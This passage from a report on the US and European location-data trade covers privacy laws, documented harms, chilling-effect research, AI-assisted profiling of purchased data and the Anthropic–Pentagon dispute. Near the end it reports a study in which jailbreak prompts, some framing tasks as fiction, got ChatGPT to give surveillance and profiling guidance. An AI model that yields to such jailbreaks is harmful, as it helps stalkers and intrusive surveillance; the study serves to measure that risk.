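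About two years later, Facebook began using face recognition to suggest names for people in photographs. Legislators had not needed to predict this use, because they had regulated a kind of data instead of a kind of company. Facebook and Google argued that the Act did not cover scans made from photographs, but federal judges let the lawsuits against them proceed.

Hardly anyone used the law in its first seven years. Facebook users sued in 2015, and the number of cases rose sharply after *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), in which the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue over a violation without showing any further harm. The iPhone users who sued Apple over location data had lost because they could not meet the federal courts' requirements.

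| Company | Disputed practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Scanning faces in users' photos | $650 million settlement, approved in 2021 |
| Google | Grouping faces in Google Photos | $100 million settlement in 2022 |
| TikTok | Collecting face and other data from app users | $92 million settlement, approved in 2022 |
| BNSF Railway | Scanning truck drivers' fingerprints | $75 million settlement, after a jury verdict that led to a $228 million award |
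| Clearview AI | Building a face database from photos on the web | Limits on its customers in 2022; a 23% stake in the company for the people affected in 2025 |

The companies also changed their practices. In November 2021 Facebook shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete over a billion face templates. It cited wider concerns about the technology, so the Illinois case was probably not the only reason. Clearview agreed to stop selling database access to most private companies nationwide, though it could still sell to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois.

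Clearview is the closest parallel to a location broker, because it had no dealings with the people in its files. Illinois residents could sue it anyway, since taking a face scan without permission was itself the violation. But they first had to learn that the company existed, and most people learned of it only when the *New York Times* wrote about it in 2020.

In 2009, Texas adopted a biometric law similar to the one in Illinois but let only the state's attorney general enforce it. No attorney general sued under that law until 2022, seven years after the first cases against Facebook in Illinois. Texas then won $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, Meta, more than twice the Illinois settlement. A public enforcer can therefore be more powerful than private plaintiffs, but it may take much longer to act.

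### The cost of the Illinois law

Critics object that the Act punished ordinary employers for paperwork failures. Many of the lawsuits were about fingerprint time clocks, and the workers often did not claim that anyone had stolen or sold their prints.

The most extreme case involved White Castle, a burger chain whose employees scanned their fingers to see their pay stubs. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers, or about $1.8 million each. The court said judges could award less and suggested that legislators look at the law again.

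In August 2024, the legislators limited each person to one payment for repeated scans by the same company. For 9,500 workers, that comes to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million for unlawful collection, and the same again for unlawful disclosure. The legislators also confirmed that an electronic signature was enough for consent.

Some companies withheld products from Illinois. In 2018, Google did not offer its app for matching selfies to paintings in the state. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there because it recognises faces. These losses were small, but they include only the products whose absence people noticed.

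The amendment took 16 years, which supports Dickinson's complaint that legislatures are slow to correct their mistakes. The same slowness protected the law from companies that wanted to weaken it, because they had to win a vote to change it, whereas preventing a vote is enough to block a new law. In 2016 the law's original sponsor, Terry Link, proposed exempting scans made from photographs, which would have helped Facebook, but he shelved the proposal after privacy groups objected.

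### States that banned the sale of precise locations

Maryland became the first state to prohibit the sale of sensitive data even with the consumer's consent, according to Manatt's *Now in Effect*. Its law covers precise location data, and four other states now ban selling that data too.

| State | When the ban took effect | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | October 2025, for processing from April 2026 | Also restricts collecting and sharing locations |
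| Oregon | January 2026 | Counts payment in something other than money as a sale |
| Virginia | July 2026 | Counts only payment in money as a sale |
| New Jersey | Enacted by early July 2026 | Requires consent for other uses |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Also requires brokers to register and delete data on request |

Under these laws, tapping "allow" no longer makes a sale acceptable. Virginia previously let companies process precise location data with informed consent but has since banned its sale, as Proskauer's *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data* (2026) explains. To enforce the ban, a regulator doesn't have to work out what users understood a permission screen to mean.

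The regulator still has to decide what counts as a precise location. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026), a location is precise if the technology can place a person, mobile device or vehicle within a radius of 1,750 feet. A circle of that size covers about a third of a square mile. App data is well within the limit, and records from the smallest tower sectors might be too. A broker could try to avoid the ban by blurring its data slightly beyond the limit. The buyer might still be able to identify some people, since Golle and Partridge found that even coarse home and work locations can single people out.

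What a ban covers also depends on how it defines "sale". Virginia counts only exchanges for money, while Maryland and Oregon include "other valuable consideration", according to Hunton's *Virginia Bans Sale of Geolocation Data* (2026). Virginia's ban therefore probably does not cover the location data that losing bidders receive without paying in advertising auctions. Maryland handles this better because it also forbids companies to collect or share precise locations unless this is strictly necessary for a service the consumer requested. Showing an advertisement in a weather app should not meet that test.

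Since July 2026, Maryland has also barred companies from knowingly selling personal data to an agency that has taken part in civil immigration enforcement within the previous six months. Such an agency needs a warrant, not just a subpoena, to get Marylanders' sensitive data from a broker, according to Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology.

The first public test came that August, when 12 organisations asked Maryland's attorney general to investigate Penlink and other companies. The groups accused Penlink of selling phone locations through Webloc, which Baltimore County's police had a contract to use (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*). Penlink called the allegations false and said it did not process or sell Marylanders' precise locations, but it did not answer questions about the police contract. If its denial is true, the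 ban may have changed a major seller's behaviour within months. The attorney general's office declined to comment.

Enforcement may be lenient at first. Until April 2027, Maryland's attorney general must consider giving companies 60 days to correct a violation (Burstein and Del Priore, 2025, *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland’s Comprehensive Privacy Law*). None of the five laws expressly lets individuals sue, as EFF pointed out, so, like the Texas biometric law, they depend on public officials to enforce them.

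California nearly joined these states. In August 2026 its legislature passed a bill to ban companies from selling or sharing precise locations and other sensitive data. Advertising groups then asked Governor Newsom to veto it, according to MediaPost's *Ad Groups Seek Veto Of California Bill Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). Newsom vetoed it, calling the "categorical ban" "a step too far", as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. This fits the interest view, though he may have shared the industry's objections without any lobbying.

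California instead lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. Connecticut has adopted a similar system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*. A single request is much easier than contacting hundreds of companies, but the system helps only people who know about it and does not reach brokers that fail to register.

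### Changing the software instead of the law

Google ended its part in geofence searches without an order from a court or legislature. By 2020 it was receiving more than 11,000 geofence warrants a year, over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. In December 2023 Google announced that it would keep Location History on users' own devices. If users chose to back it up, Google would store an encrypted copy it could not read. It also shortened the default retention period from 18 months to three.

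In 2025, Google finished moving Location History from its servers to users' devices. Police can still seek a suspect's phone, but they can no longer use Location History to find suspects among millions of users. The change worked without inspectors or lawsuits, and it protected people who had never heard of geofence warrants.

Google's change also had drawbacks. Police lost the method that had led them to Okello Chatrie. Users could no longer view their location histories in a web browser, and a technical fault in early 2025 erased some people's records. The change affected only Google's database. Other apps still store locations, and mobile carriers cannot copy Google's solution because they need to know where a phone is to connect it.

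Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the phone gives the app zeros instead of the advertising identifier that links the user's activity between apps. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, which suggests that many people refused.

The prompt makes location readings from different apps harder to join, but it does not stop an app from collecting locations, which requires a separate permission. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple's change and found about as many tracking tools in them afterward. A few apps got around the prompt by using other details of the phone to create a shared identifier. The netzpolitik.org sample, from a single day three years after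 the change, still contained 47 million identifiers, though many probably came from Android phones, which supply an identifier unless the user deletes it.

Apple's change may also have reduced financial fraud. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) found that fraud complaints fell more after the change in areas with more iPhone users, by about 3% for every 10% increase in their share. But in 2025 France's competition regulator fined Apple €150 million over the way it had introduced the prompt, partly because the rules burdened small publishers that depended on advertising.

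The companies that made these changes can reverse them. Google could start storing histories on its servers again, and Apple warned in 2025 that pressure from European regulators might force it to withdraw the prompt there. A law could make these changes harder to undo. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would stop an operating system or app from reversing a user's privacy setting without consent. The bill would protect users' settings but would not require Google to keep its current design.

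### Which features went with results

| Measure | What it covers | Who enforces it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ePrivacy Directive, 2002 | Carriers' location data | National regulators | Apps escaped its location rules |
| GDPR, 2018 | Nearly all personal data | Regulators, and individuals who prove damage | Brokers still offered locations in 2025 |
| Illinois Act, 2008 | Face scans, fingerprints and similar data | Anyone affected, for a fixed sum | Large settlements and some changed products |
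| Texas biometric law, 2009 | Much the same data | Attorney general | No lawsuit until 2022, then $1.4 billion |
| State sale bans, 2025–26 | Precise locations | Public officials | Too early to tell |
| Google's redesign, 2023–25 | Location History | Not needed | Google could no longer answer geofence warrants |

Broad scope helped but was not enough. In both the United States and Europe, rules for phone carriers did not cover apps, whereas Illinois's law applied to Facebook's photo tool because it regulated a type of data rather than a type of company. The GDPR was broader than any of these laws, yet data brokers still gave away Europeans' location data as free samples.

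A clear test for violations seems to help. In Illinois the test is whether a company has a signed release, while a European regulator must judge whether consent was informed and freely given. The right to sue matters too, especially when people do not have to prove a loss. The GDPR also lets individuals claim compensation, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that they must show damage as well as a violation.

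These features overlap, so we cannot tell from six cases how much each one contributed. Illinois also had an advantage that a location law would lack, because workers know when they press a finger to a time clock, while phone owners rarely know when a broker sells their movements. A right to sue over location data would therefore probably need compulsory disclosure as well. Google's approach avoids this problem because a company cannot sell or surrender a history it does not hold, but it works only for services that do not need a central copy.

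The state bans will soon provide better evidence, and checking whether they work need not be expensive. Reporters or regulators could ask brokers for free samples of location data, as the Germans did, and count the phones that appear in Maryland.

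## What the delay cost, and what it gained

The rules in Europe and Illinois also had drawbacks, including lawsuits over time clocks and fewer new apps. Whether an early rule in the United States would have been worth similar drawbacks depends on how much harm the location trade did while it had few limits, and which benefits the rule would have put at risk.

Assessing the harms and benefits of the delay requires distinguishing collection from resale. A weather app collects data when it stores its users' locations. Resale happens when the app passes the data to a broker and the broker passes them on. A ban on sale would have eliminated only the harms and benefits that depended on resale.

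### Harms that came through brokers

In July 2021 Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill resigned as the top administrator of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. *The Pillar*, a Catholic newsletter, was about to allege that he had regularly used the gay dating app Grindr and visited gay bars from 2018 to 2020, according to TIME's *How the Alleged Outing of a Catholic Priest Shows the Sorry State*. The newsletter had obtained commercial app data and matched one phone to him. Gizmodo's *A Priest Was Outed by His Phone's Location Data* quotes the newsletter's report that the phone sent signals from Grindr almost daily during parts of those years, including from his office, his employer's residence and bishops' meetings in other cities.

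The phone's link to Burrill is an inference, though a strong one, because few phones would have been in all those places. Outsiders cannot easily check this inference because, according to Religion News Service, *The Pillar* did not name its data supplier. Privacy experts cited in *Top U.S. Catholic Church official resigns* thought the method was legal, and some could not recall an earlier public case of its use.

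An anti-abortion advertising campaign affected many more people. From November 2019 to the summer of 2022, the Veritas Society, a group Wisconsin Right to Life had set up, paid for advertisements aimed at people who had visited reproductive health clinics. Wyden (2024) described the campaign in a letter to the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Staff at an advertising agency used the broker Near Intelligence's website to draw a line around each clinic's building and car park. The agency's co-founder told the senator's staff that it had targeted visitors to 600 Planned Parenthood locations. Near's privacy officer confirmed the company had no technical controls to prevent such targeting until the summer of 2022.

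These admissions leave little doubt about the targeting, but its scale and effects are less clear. The Veritas Society said it delivered 14.3 million advertisements in Wisconsin in 2020. That is the number of advertisements, not people reached, and the group may have wanted to impress donors. Wyden's letter gives no evidence that the campaign changed anyone's decision or revealed any patient's name.

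Location data can also endanger soldiers. In April 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Congress it had received "multiple threat reports" about adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. According to *In Letter to DoD, Heinrich Reveals That Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, this was the first time the Pentagon had confirmed such use in an active war zone. A threat report is a warning, and Central Command did not say that any attack had relied on the data. It gave no further specifics, according to Satter's *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*. Wyden and Harrigan, a Republican congressman, later asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out whether the data came from personal phones. In September the military turned off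 advertising trackers on devices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military turns off location trackers on devices*.

Congress had banned brokers from selling precise locations to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea two years earlier. If one of those governments was behind the reports, it may have bought the data through a middleman or from a broker outside the United States.

Brokers' files can also reach people who never paid for them. On 4 January 2025, a month after Gravy Analytics settled with the FTC, an intruder told the company that they had broken into its cloud storage. The intruder had apparently used a misappropriated access key, according to Gravy Analytics' *Notification of a Personal Data Breach to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority* (2025). TechRadar's *Privacy of millions worldwide compromised as huge data location broker got hacked* reported that the leaked sample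 contained over 30 million locations. Experts thought the data looked genuine, according to Reuters' *Location tracking company Unacast tells Norway its data was hacked, broadcaster says* (2025).

The theft is well established, but it is unclear what anyone did with the files. An analyst quoted in 404 Media's *Hackers claim massive breach of location data giant, threaten to leak data* said the theft might be the first major breach of a company that sells location data in bulk. Gravy had not decided whether to notify the people affected. Notifying them could have been difficult because brokers' raw files rarely name anyone.

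### Harms that needed no broker

Jorge Molina went to jail because of data that Google had collected and gave to police under a warrant. In March 2018, someone in a white Honda shot a man dead in Avondale, Arizona. About a week later, police drafted a geofence warrant, and Google gave them four accounts that had been active nearby. One belonged to Molina, who owned a white Honda. That December, officers arrested Molina, then 23, at work and told him they knew "one hundred percent" that his phone had been at the scene, according to Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder*. He spent six days in jail. Prosecutors never charged him, but he lost his job and car and had to drop out of college.

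Molina had a good alibi. A friend had said goodbye to him at his home at about 12:11 a.m., a minute before the shooting two miles away, and her Uber receipt supported this. According to his lawsuit against the city, his stepfather had been using one of Molina's old phones, which was still logged in to Molina's Google account. California police arrested the stepfather in March 2019 in connection with the killing. If the lawsuit is right about the old phone, Google's data may have placed the phone correctly while the detectives were wrong about who was carrying it. The lawsuit also alleges that the detectives had known for months that the data often showed Molina in two places at once.

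Phone networks can reveal locations without anyone buying a file. Networks use an old protocol called SS7 to exchange the information needed to connect calls and texts. First Wap, a Jakarta company, exploited SS7 to trick networks into revealing a phone's location. A customer could type in a phone number and get a location within seconds. Lighthouse Reports' *Surveillance Secrets* (2025) analysed an archive of 1.5 million records from this system, covering more than 14,000 phone numbers in over 160 countries. Reporters identified 1,500 of the people behind those numbers, according to IJ4EU, a journalism fund.

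The archive included a teacher, a therapist and a woman whom a man stalked for ten months, even while she was on holiday in Goa. The surveillance industry, however, says that only governments use such tools, to fight serious crime. The archive also showed that someone had tracked associates of the Rwandan opposition leader Patrick Karegeya before his assassination in Johannesburg, though not that the tracking helped his killers. First Wap denied any illegal activity and said it did not track anyone itself.

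The archive's data drop off in 2015, according to The World's *Undercover investigation reveals little-known software tool used for tracking ordinary people* (2025), so we can't use it to tell how common such tracking is today. But the method is still in use. Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, cites Citizen Lab's finding that more than 1,700 attacks came from a single network address in about a year and a half up to April 2025. Over 92% of that address's traffic was location tracking.

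The table gives estimates of what a ban on selling or disclosing location data would have done in each case, and what a duty to delete the data within a day would have done.

| Case | Ban on sale and disclosure | Deletion within a day |
|---|---|---|
| Burrill | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it, since the report used years of data |
| Clinic advertisements | Would have stopped Near, but not a platform targeting its own users | Would have left only same-day targeting |
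| Troops | Might have helped, unless the data came from abroad | Would have hidden past routines, but not current positions |
| Gravy theft | Would have left little to steal | Would have made the theft much smaller |
| Molina | No effect, because police had a warrant | Would have prevented it, since police asked about a week later |
| First Wap | No effect on deceived networks | No effect on live tracking |

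Even if disclosure were banned, advertisers could still locate someone. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington showed that they could set an advertisement to appear only on one phone and only near a chosen spot. If it appeared, they knew the phone was there. One of them said in late 2025 that this had not fundamentally changed, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' report *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*.

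### Why nobody can count the harm

These cases became public because a journalist, a senator, a hacker or a wronged suspect drew attention to them. Most people in a broker's files do not know who has looked at their data. Buyers can also be hard to trace. Near sold location data to a defence contractor for three years, under a contract that allowed resale, although its website said for years that it did not sell data to governments or for defence. Near's privacy officer told Wyden's staff about the sales only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them.

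Unlike spyware, tracking through advertising data leaves no trace on the phone, a technologist told CPJ. This makes it hard for people to confirm a suspicion that they were tracked. Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist living in exile in Berlin, has been threatened and followed. Reporters found her home and other places she visited in a broker's free sample of data. She fears that Egyptian officials used such data to find her, but nobody has shown that they did. Joseph Cox, a journalist who has covered the trade for years, warned CPJ against assuming that every purchase is useful to a stalker or a spy, because the data is sometimes poor.

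Suppose six cases of stalking with brokered data had come to light. The total would have been about 60 if one case in ten became public, and about 600,000 if one in 100,000 did. Nobody knows what share of cases becomes public, so the number of known cases hardly narrows down the total.

Lawsuits do not fill the gap either, even when people know someone has stolen their data. In August 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed claims over a breach at a health technology company, according to Mealey's *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026). Six of the 17 named plaintiffs described specific harms, but none could tie them to the breach.

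### Whether fear of tracking changes behaviour

Surveillance may also stop people from doing lawful things, which researchers call a chilling effect. For example, a source who worked for a surveillance company met the journalist Jack Poulson in person, then realised that the company could probably tell from their phones that they had met. The source panicked and stopped speaking to him, Poulson told CPJ.

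A visit that someone decides against leaves no record, so these effects are hard to measure. In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer called the behavioural assumptions behind the idea "most likely unprovable", as quoted in the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Since then, researchers have found some evidence for them.

One of the best experiments is by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026). They sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt included a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, which were randomly assigned to mention data collection with a 70% probability. For example, one version of an article covered abortion bans in US states, and the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of those bans. Participants then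 reported how comfortable they felt sharing an opinion online, searching for information or revealing something personal. Each person saw both kinds of prompt, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers with and without the mention of data collection.

The effects were small. Comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds of feeling comfortable with a search fell by 13%, which would lower a 70% chance of feeling comfortable to about 67%. The odds of feeling comfortable disclosing personal information fell by 23%. People who happened to see more of the surveillance prompts over the six weeks were less comfortable with searching overall, but not clearly less comfortable with the other two activities.

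Festic and colleagues think they underestimated the effect, because participants trusted the university and already lived with constant data collection. But they could have overestimated it. The surveillance versions raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, much less than they lowered comfort with sharing opinions. An article about women deleting an app may have made the topic itself seem riskier. The experiment also did not test whether people avoid places.

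Karpa (2026) found an effect of similar size under an authoritarian government. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, in which a reminder of government surveillance reduced answers to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. Assuring people that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference, which may mean that people who fear surveillance do not easily believe a promise of privacy.

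Evidence from ordinary life is mixed. The Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* ruling ended the constitutional right to abortion, and the press warned that prosecutors could use data from period-tracking apps. *The Chilling Effects of Dobbs* (Penney, Citron and Shore Ingber, 2025) found that Wikipedia views and Google searches about the apps then fell. But Public Health Post's *Period Apps After Dobbs* reports that use of the apps rose from 37% to 45% of women surveyed. Some users may still have quit, because the surveys before and after the ruling questioned different women, as Ohio State University's *Fertility tracking has increased in some states post-Dobbs* notes.

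This research does not support the strongest claims about chilling effects. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* argues that acceptance of same-sex relationships grew partly because people could experiment before society approved, and that pervasive surveillance would make such progress impossible. That history makes the concern reasonable, but a change of a few percentage points in survey answers cannot show what would happen to a society over decades.

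### Which benefits depended on resale

The largest benefit of phone location is probably faster help in emergencies. In 2015 the FCC estimated that locating mobile callers better could save about 10,000 lives a year, extrapolating from a study of ambulance response times in Salt Lake City. Even a tenth of that would outweigh the proven harms above. But emergency calls don't involve selling data, so a ban on sales would not have affected them.

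Navigation would have survived too. Google's live traffic maps would also have survived, because the company can collect location data from its own users. Smaller traffic services that buy this data from apps, carmakers and vehicle fleets would have suffered. A strict ban might therefore have helped the largest companies, as the GDPR briefly helped the largest suppliers of website technology.

The location data that has helped police solve crimes has mainly come from records that companies kept and had to hand over. Police identified Okello Chatrie as a suspect from such records. A rule requiring deletion after one day would have erased that evidence, but it would also have spared Molina. Police have also benefited from purchased data. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US authorities had used it to detect phones moving through a smugglers' tunnel between Mexico and a closed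 fast-food restaurant in Arizona. A ban on selling location data would have removed that tool, though police with a suspected place and time could still have sought a warrant for companies' records.

Some important epidemic research used location data that had not been sold. Researchers studied how travellers spread malaria in Kenya using a mobile carrier's records from nearly 15 million phones, and Google published summaries of people's movements during the Covid-19 pandemic. But a prominent American model of where people caught the virus relied on SafeGraph, a broker whose data covered the movements of 98 million people. That model is one of the best arguments for the trade in location data. It used counts of trips from neighbourhoods to shops, restaurants and other places, so a law could have allowed such counts while banning the sale of individual histories. However, somebody would still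 have had to collect those histories, and smaller research groups might have lost access.

Free apps depend most on passing data to others. EFF technologists quoted by CPJ explain that including a phone's location can raise the price of an app's advertising space. The amount of income apps would lose under a ban is uncertain. Estimates from studies of browser cookies, which do a similar job on websites, vary widely. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti found that a cookie added only about 4% to a publisher's revenue from an advertisement. Johnson, Shriver and Du found that advertisements shown to Americans who had opted out of tracking sold for 52% less. If a ban had reduced apps' advertising income by the higher figure, some would have closed or started charging users.

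A ban on selling location data would therefore have preserved most of the benefits, though free apps, smaller traffic services, researchers and investigators would have lost something. It would probably have been worthwhile even if the hidden harm is only moderately larger than the known cases suggest. Limits on collecting the data are harder to justify on this evidence, because they would also have weakened traffic maps and criminal investigations.

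### Evidence that would settle the balance

The most useful evidence would come from the brokers' logs. A regulator could draw a random sample of searches and require customers to explain the purpose of each one. Unlike another exposé, this would give a rate of misuse. It would miss harm from files customers downloaded and searched on their own computers, so the regulator would need to inspect some customers too.

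Recent changes in law and software could help researchers measure the benefits. They could compare advertising income per user in Maryland, which now has a sale ban, with income per user in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which has none. Google's redesign ended searches of its Location History nationwide in 2025. If police forces that had relied heavily on those searches now solve fewer robberies than similar forces that rarely used them, the difference would indicate how many robberies a deletion rule would leave unsolved.

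To find harms that victims do not know about, a regulator could require brokers to send a random sample of people their location histories and the names of the companies or people who bought them. Researchers could then ask the recipients whether the information explained a stalking incident, a lost job or a visit from the police, and whether they changed where they went after seeing it. If very few reported harm or changed their habits, Thierer's doubts about the danger would look much stronger.

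## AI analysis of purchased location data

To expose Monsignor Burrill, *The Pillar* had to pick one phone out of a commercial location file and work out whose it was. It had little reason to do the same for everyone else in the file. Studying a stranger's movements takes hours, which has protected most people whose locations are for sale. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do much of this work, so an agency could learn far more about far more people from records it can already buy.

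Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this forecast during a dispute with the US military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he warned that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a huge scale.

### What a model adds

An ordinary program, without AI, can find where each phone in a file spends its nights and working days. The slow part is using those places to identify the phone's owner and then piecing together an account of that person's life.

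An analyst starts by linking datasets. A location file, a county's property records and a hospital's staff page have different formats, and a model can write the code to join them. It can also use text that ordinary matching software handles badly, such as a restaurant review that mentions when the writer ate there.

The next task is to work out whose phone it is. If the phone is usually in a tower block overnight, a model can check each resident against staff lists, sports results and social media accounts until it finds one who fits the phone's other stops, though it may pick the wrong person.

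Once the phone is linked to a name, the model can summarise its owner's life. At Gravy Analytics' average of 17 readings a day, a year's record has about 6,200 points. A summary of these might show that a man left the family home in March and began weekly visits to a cancer clinic in May. But he might be driving his mother there rather than being treated himself. Detectives apparently misread Jorge Molina's location data too, and a fluent summary could make such a mistake harder to notice.

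Finally, an official could query the whole file in plain language. She might ask which phones were at both of last month's protests, who owns them and which of the owners work for the government. Brokers' tools can already list the phones inside a boundary. The model would add the name and life history of each phone's owner.

### A cost example

In an example with invented figures, an agency has a year of location data on 10,000 people who attended a demonstration and wants a one-page profile of each. An analyst needs three hours per profile and costs $60 an hour.

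For each person, a model reads a million tokens (fragments of words), enough to go through the year's record several times and consult other sources, and writes 10,000 tokens. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, this costs $3.15. An analyst then spends six minutes checking the profile, which adds $6.

| | Analysts alone | Model, with an analyst checking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $180 | $9.15 |
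| Cost for 10,000 people | $1.8 million | $91,500 |
| Analysts' time | 30,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

The analysts' 30,000 hours would take about 16 people a year to work, while one person could do the checking in about six months. Even if the model cost ten times as much, a profile would cost $37.50, about a fifth of what an analyst's would. Skipping the check would save more money, but if one profile in ten were wrong, the agency would hold false accounts of 1,000 people.

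Saving $171 per person matters for crowds, because nobody would previously have paid an analyst to study them. It is unimportant for a single murder suspect, since the police would pay for the analyst anyway.

It also changes which expense most limits surveillance. US Special Operations Command paid $590,000 for a year of one broker's data. The analysts in this example would cost three times that amount, and the model less than a sixth of it. A ban on buying the data would therefore restrict an agency more than it would have when staff time was the main constraint.

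### How willing ChatGPT is to help

Measured evidence covers much less than the forecast. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) put 110 surveillance requests to the public website version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven kinds of task, including profiling individuals, inferring private facts about them and writing surveillance code. Half were in plain language, and half were "jailbreaks", which are written to get around a model's safeguards, for instance by presenting the task as fiction.

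ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of the 55 plain requests. When Hussain repeated the other 22 with a standard jailbreak phrase in front, eight more succeeded. Of the 55 requests written as jailbreaks, 40 worked, and 35 of those 40 answers neither mentioned law or ethics nor suggested a less intrusive alternative.

Some answers described the steps above. When asked how to profile a person, ChatGPT suggested comparing names and usernames across property and court records, social media and data brokers' listings to infer an address and daily routine. One jailbreak produced a method for finding people's homes from where they posted at night, similar to what John Krumm did with GPS data from cars.

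These figures do not show how often ChatGPT would help an ordinary user, because Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to bring out a range of answers. One person graded the answers, though two AI graders agreed with her at least 84% of the time. Hussain accepts that much of the advice was already available in manuals and forums, but argues that ChatGPT adds risk by combining and adapting it in one conversation.

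For purchased location data, the larger limitation is that the experiment tested ChatGPT's advice without giving it a location file, so its answers do not show whether it could match phones to the right names. ChatGPT's public safeguards also matter more for stalkers than for government agencies, which can negotiate their own terms.

Repeating Krumm's experiment with a current model would be more informative. Volunteers could provide a few weeks of their location records, and researchers could count how many volunteers the model named correctly and how many it mistook for someone else, and record what each attempt cost.

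### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

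On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

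He refused publicly on 26 February. His main example of the surveillance he feared was that the government can buy "detailed records of Americans' movements" without a warrant. He argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

The Pentagon maintained that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal and that it had no plans to conduct it, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

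Both sides may have been sincere, because they could mean different things by "mass surveillance". If it means spying that the law forbids, a promise to obey the law rules it out. But the Defense Intelligence Agency did not think it needed a warrant to buy location data, so the Pentagon could consider analysing millions of purchased records lawful while Amodei considered it mass surveillance.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

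### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The original terms allowed "all lawful purposes" and prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios noted that this prohibition did not cover location data bought from brokers.

After a public backlash, OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March, which the two sides had not yet formally signed. The clause bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including by buying or using "commercially acquired" personal information. The Pentagon added that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

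In one respect the clause is stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance, whereas OpenAI's wording also covers deliberately tracking a single American.

Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, doubted that the deal would stop the analysis of bulk purchases. When the military buys location data from around the world, it expects to receive some Americans' records, which it calls incidental because it did not set out to collect them. He cited a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users whose data the military bought. If just 1% of those users were American, the purchase would have included nearly a million Americans without any "deliberate" tracking.

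He also questioned the word "surveillance". The government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. On that reading, officials could use a model to identify which Americans in a purchased file had attended a protest. The clause's reference to the "use" of purchased information counts against this reading, and a court might well reject it. But the laws that the clause cites do not generally define "tracking" or "monitoring", and a court could rule on the question only if a case came before it.

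OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance laws even if Congress or the Pentagon later weakens them. This helps less with location data, because no federal law clearly prevents agencies from buying it, so protection depends almost entirely on the contract's new wording.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, so the company sued in two courts.

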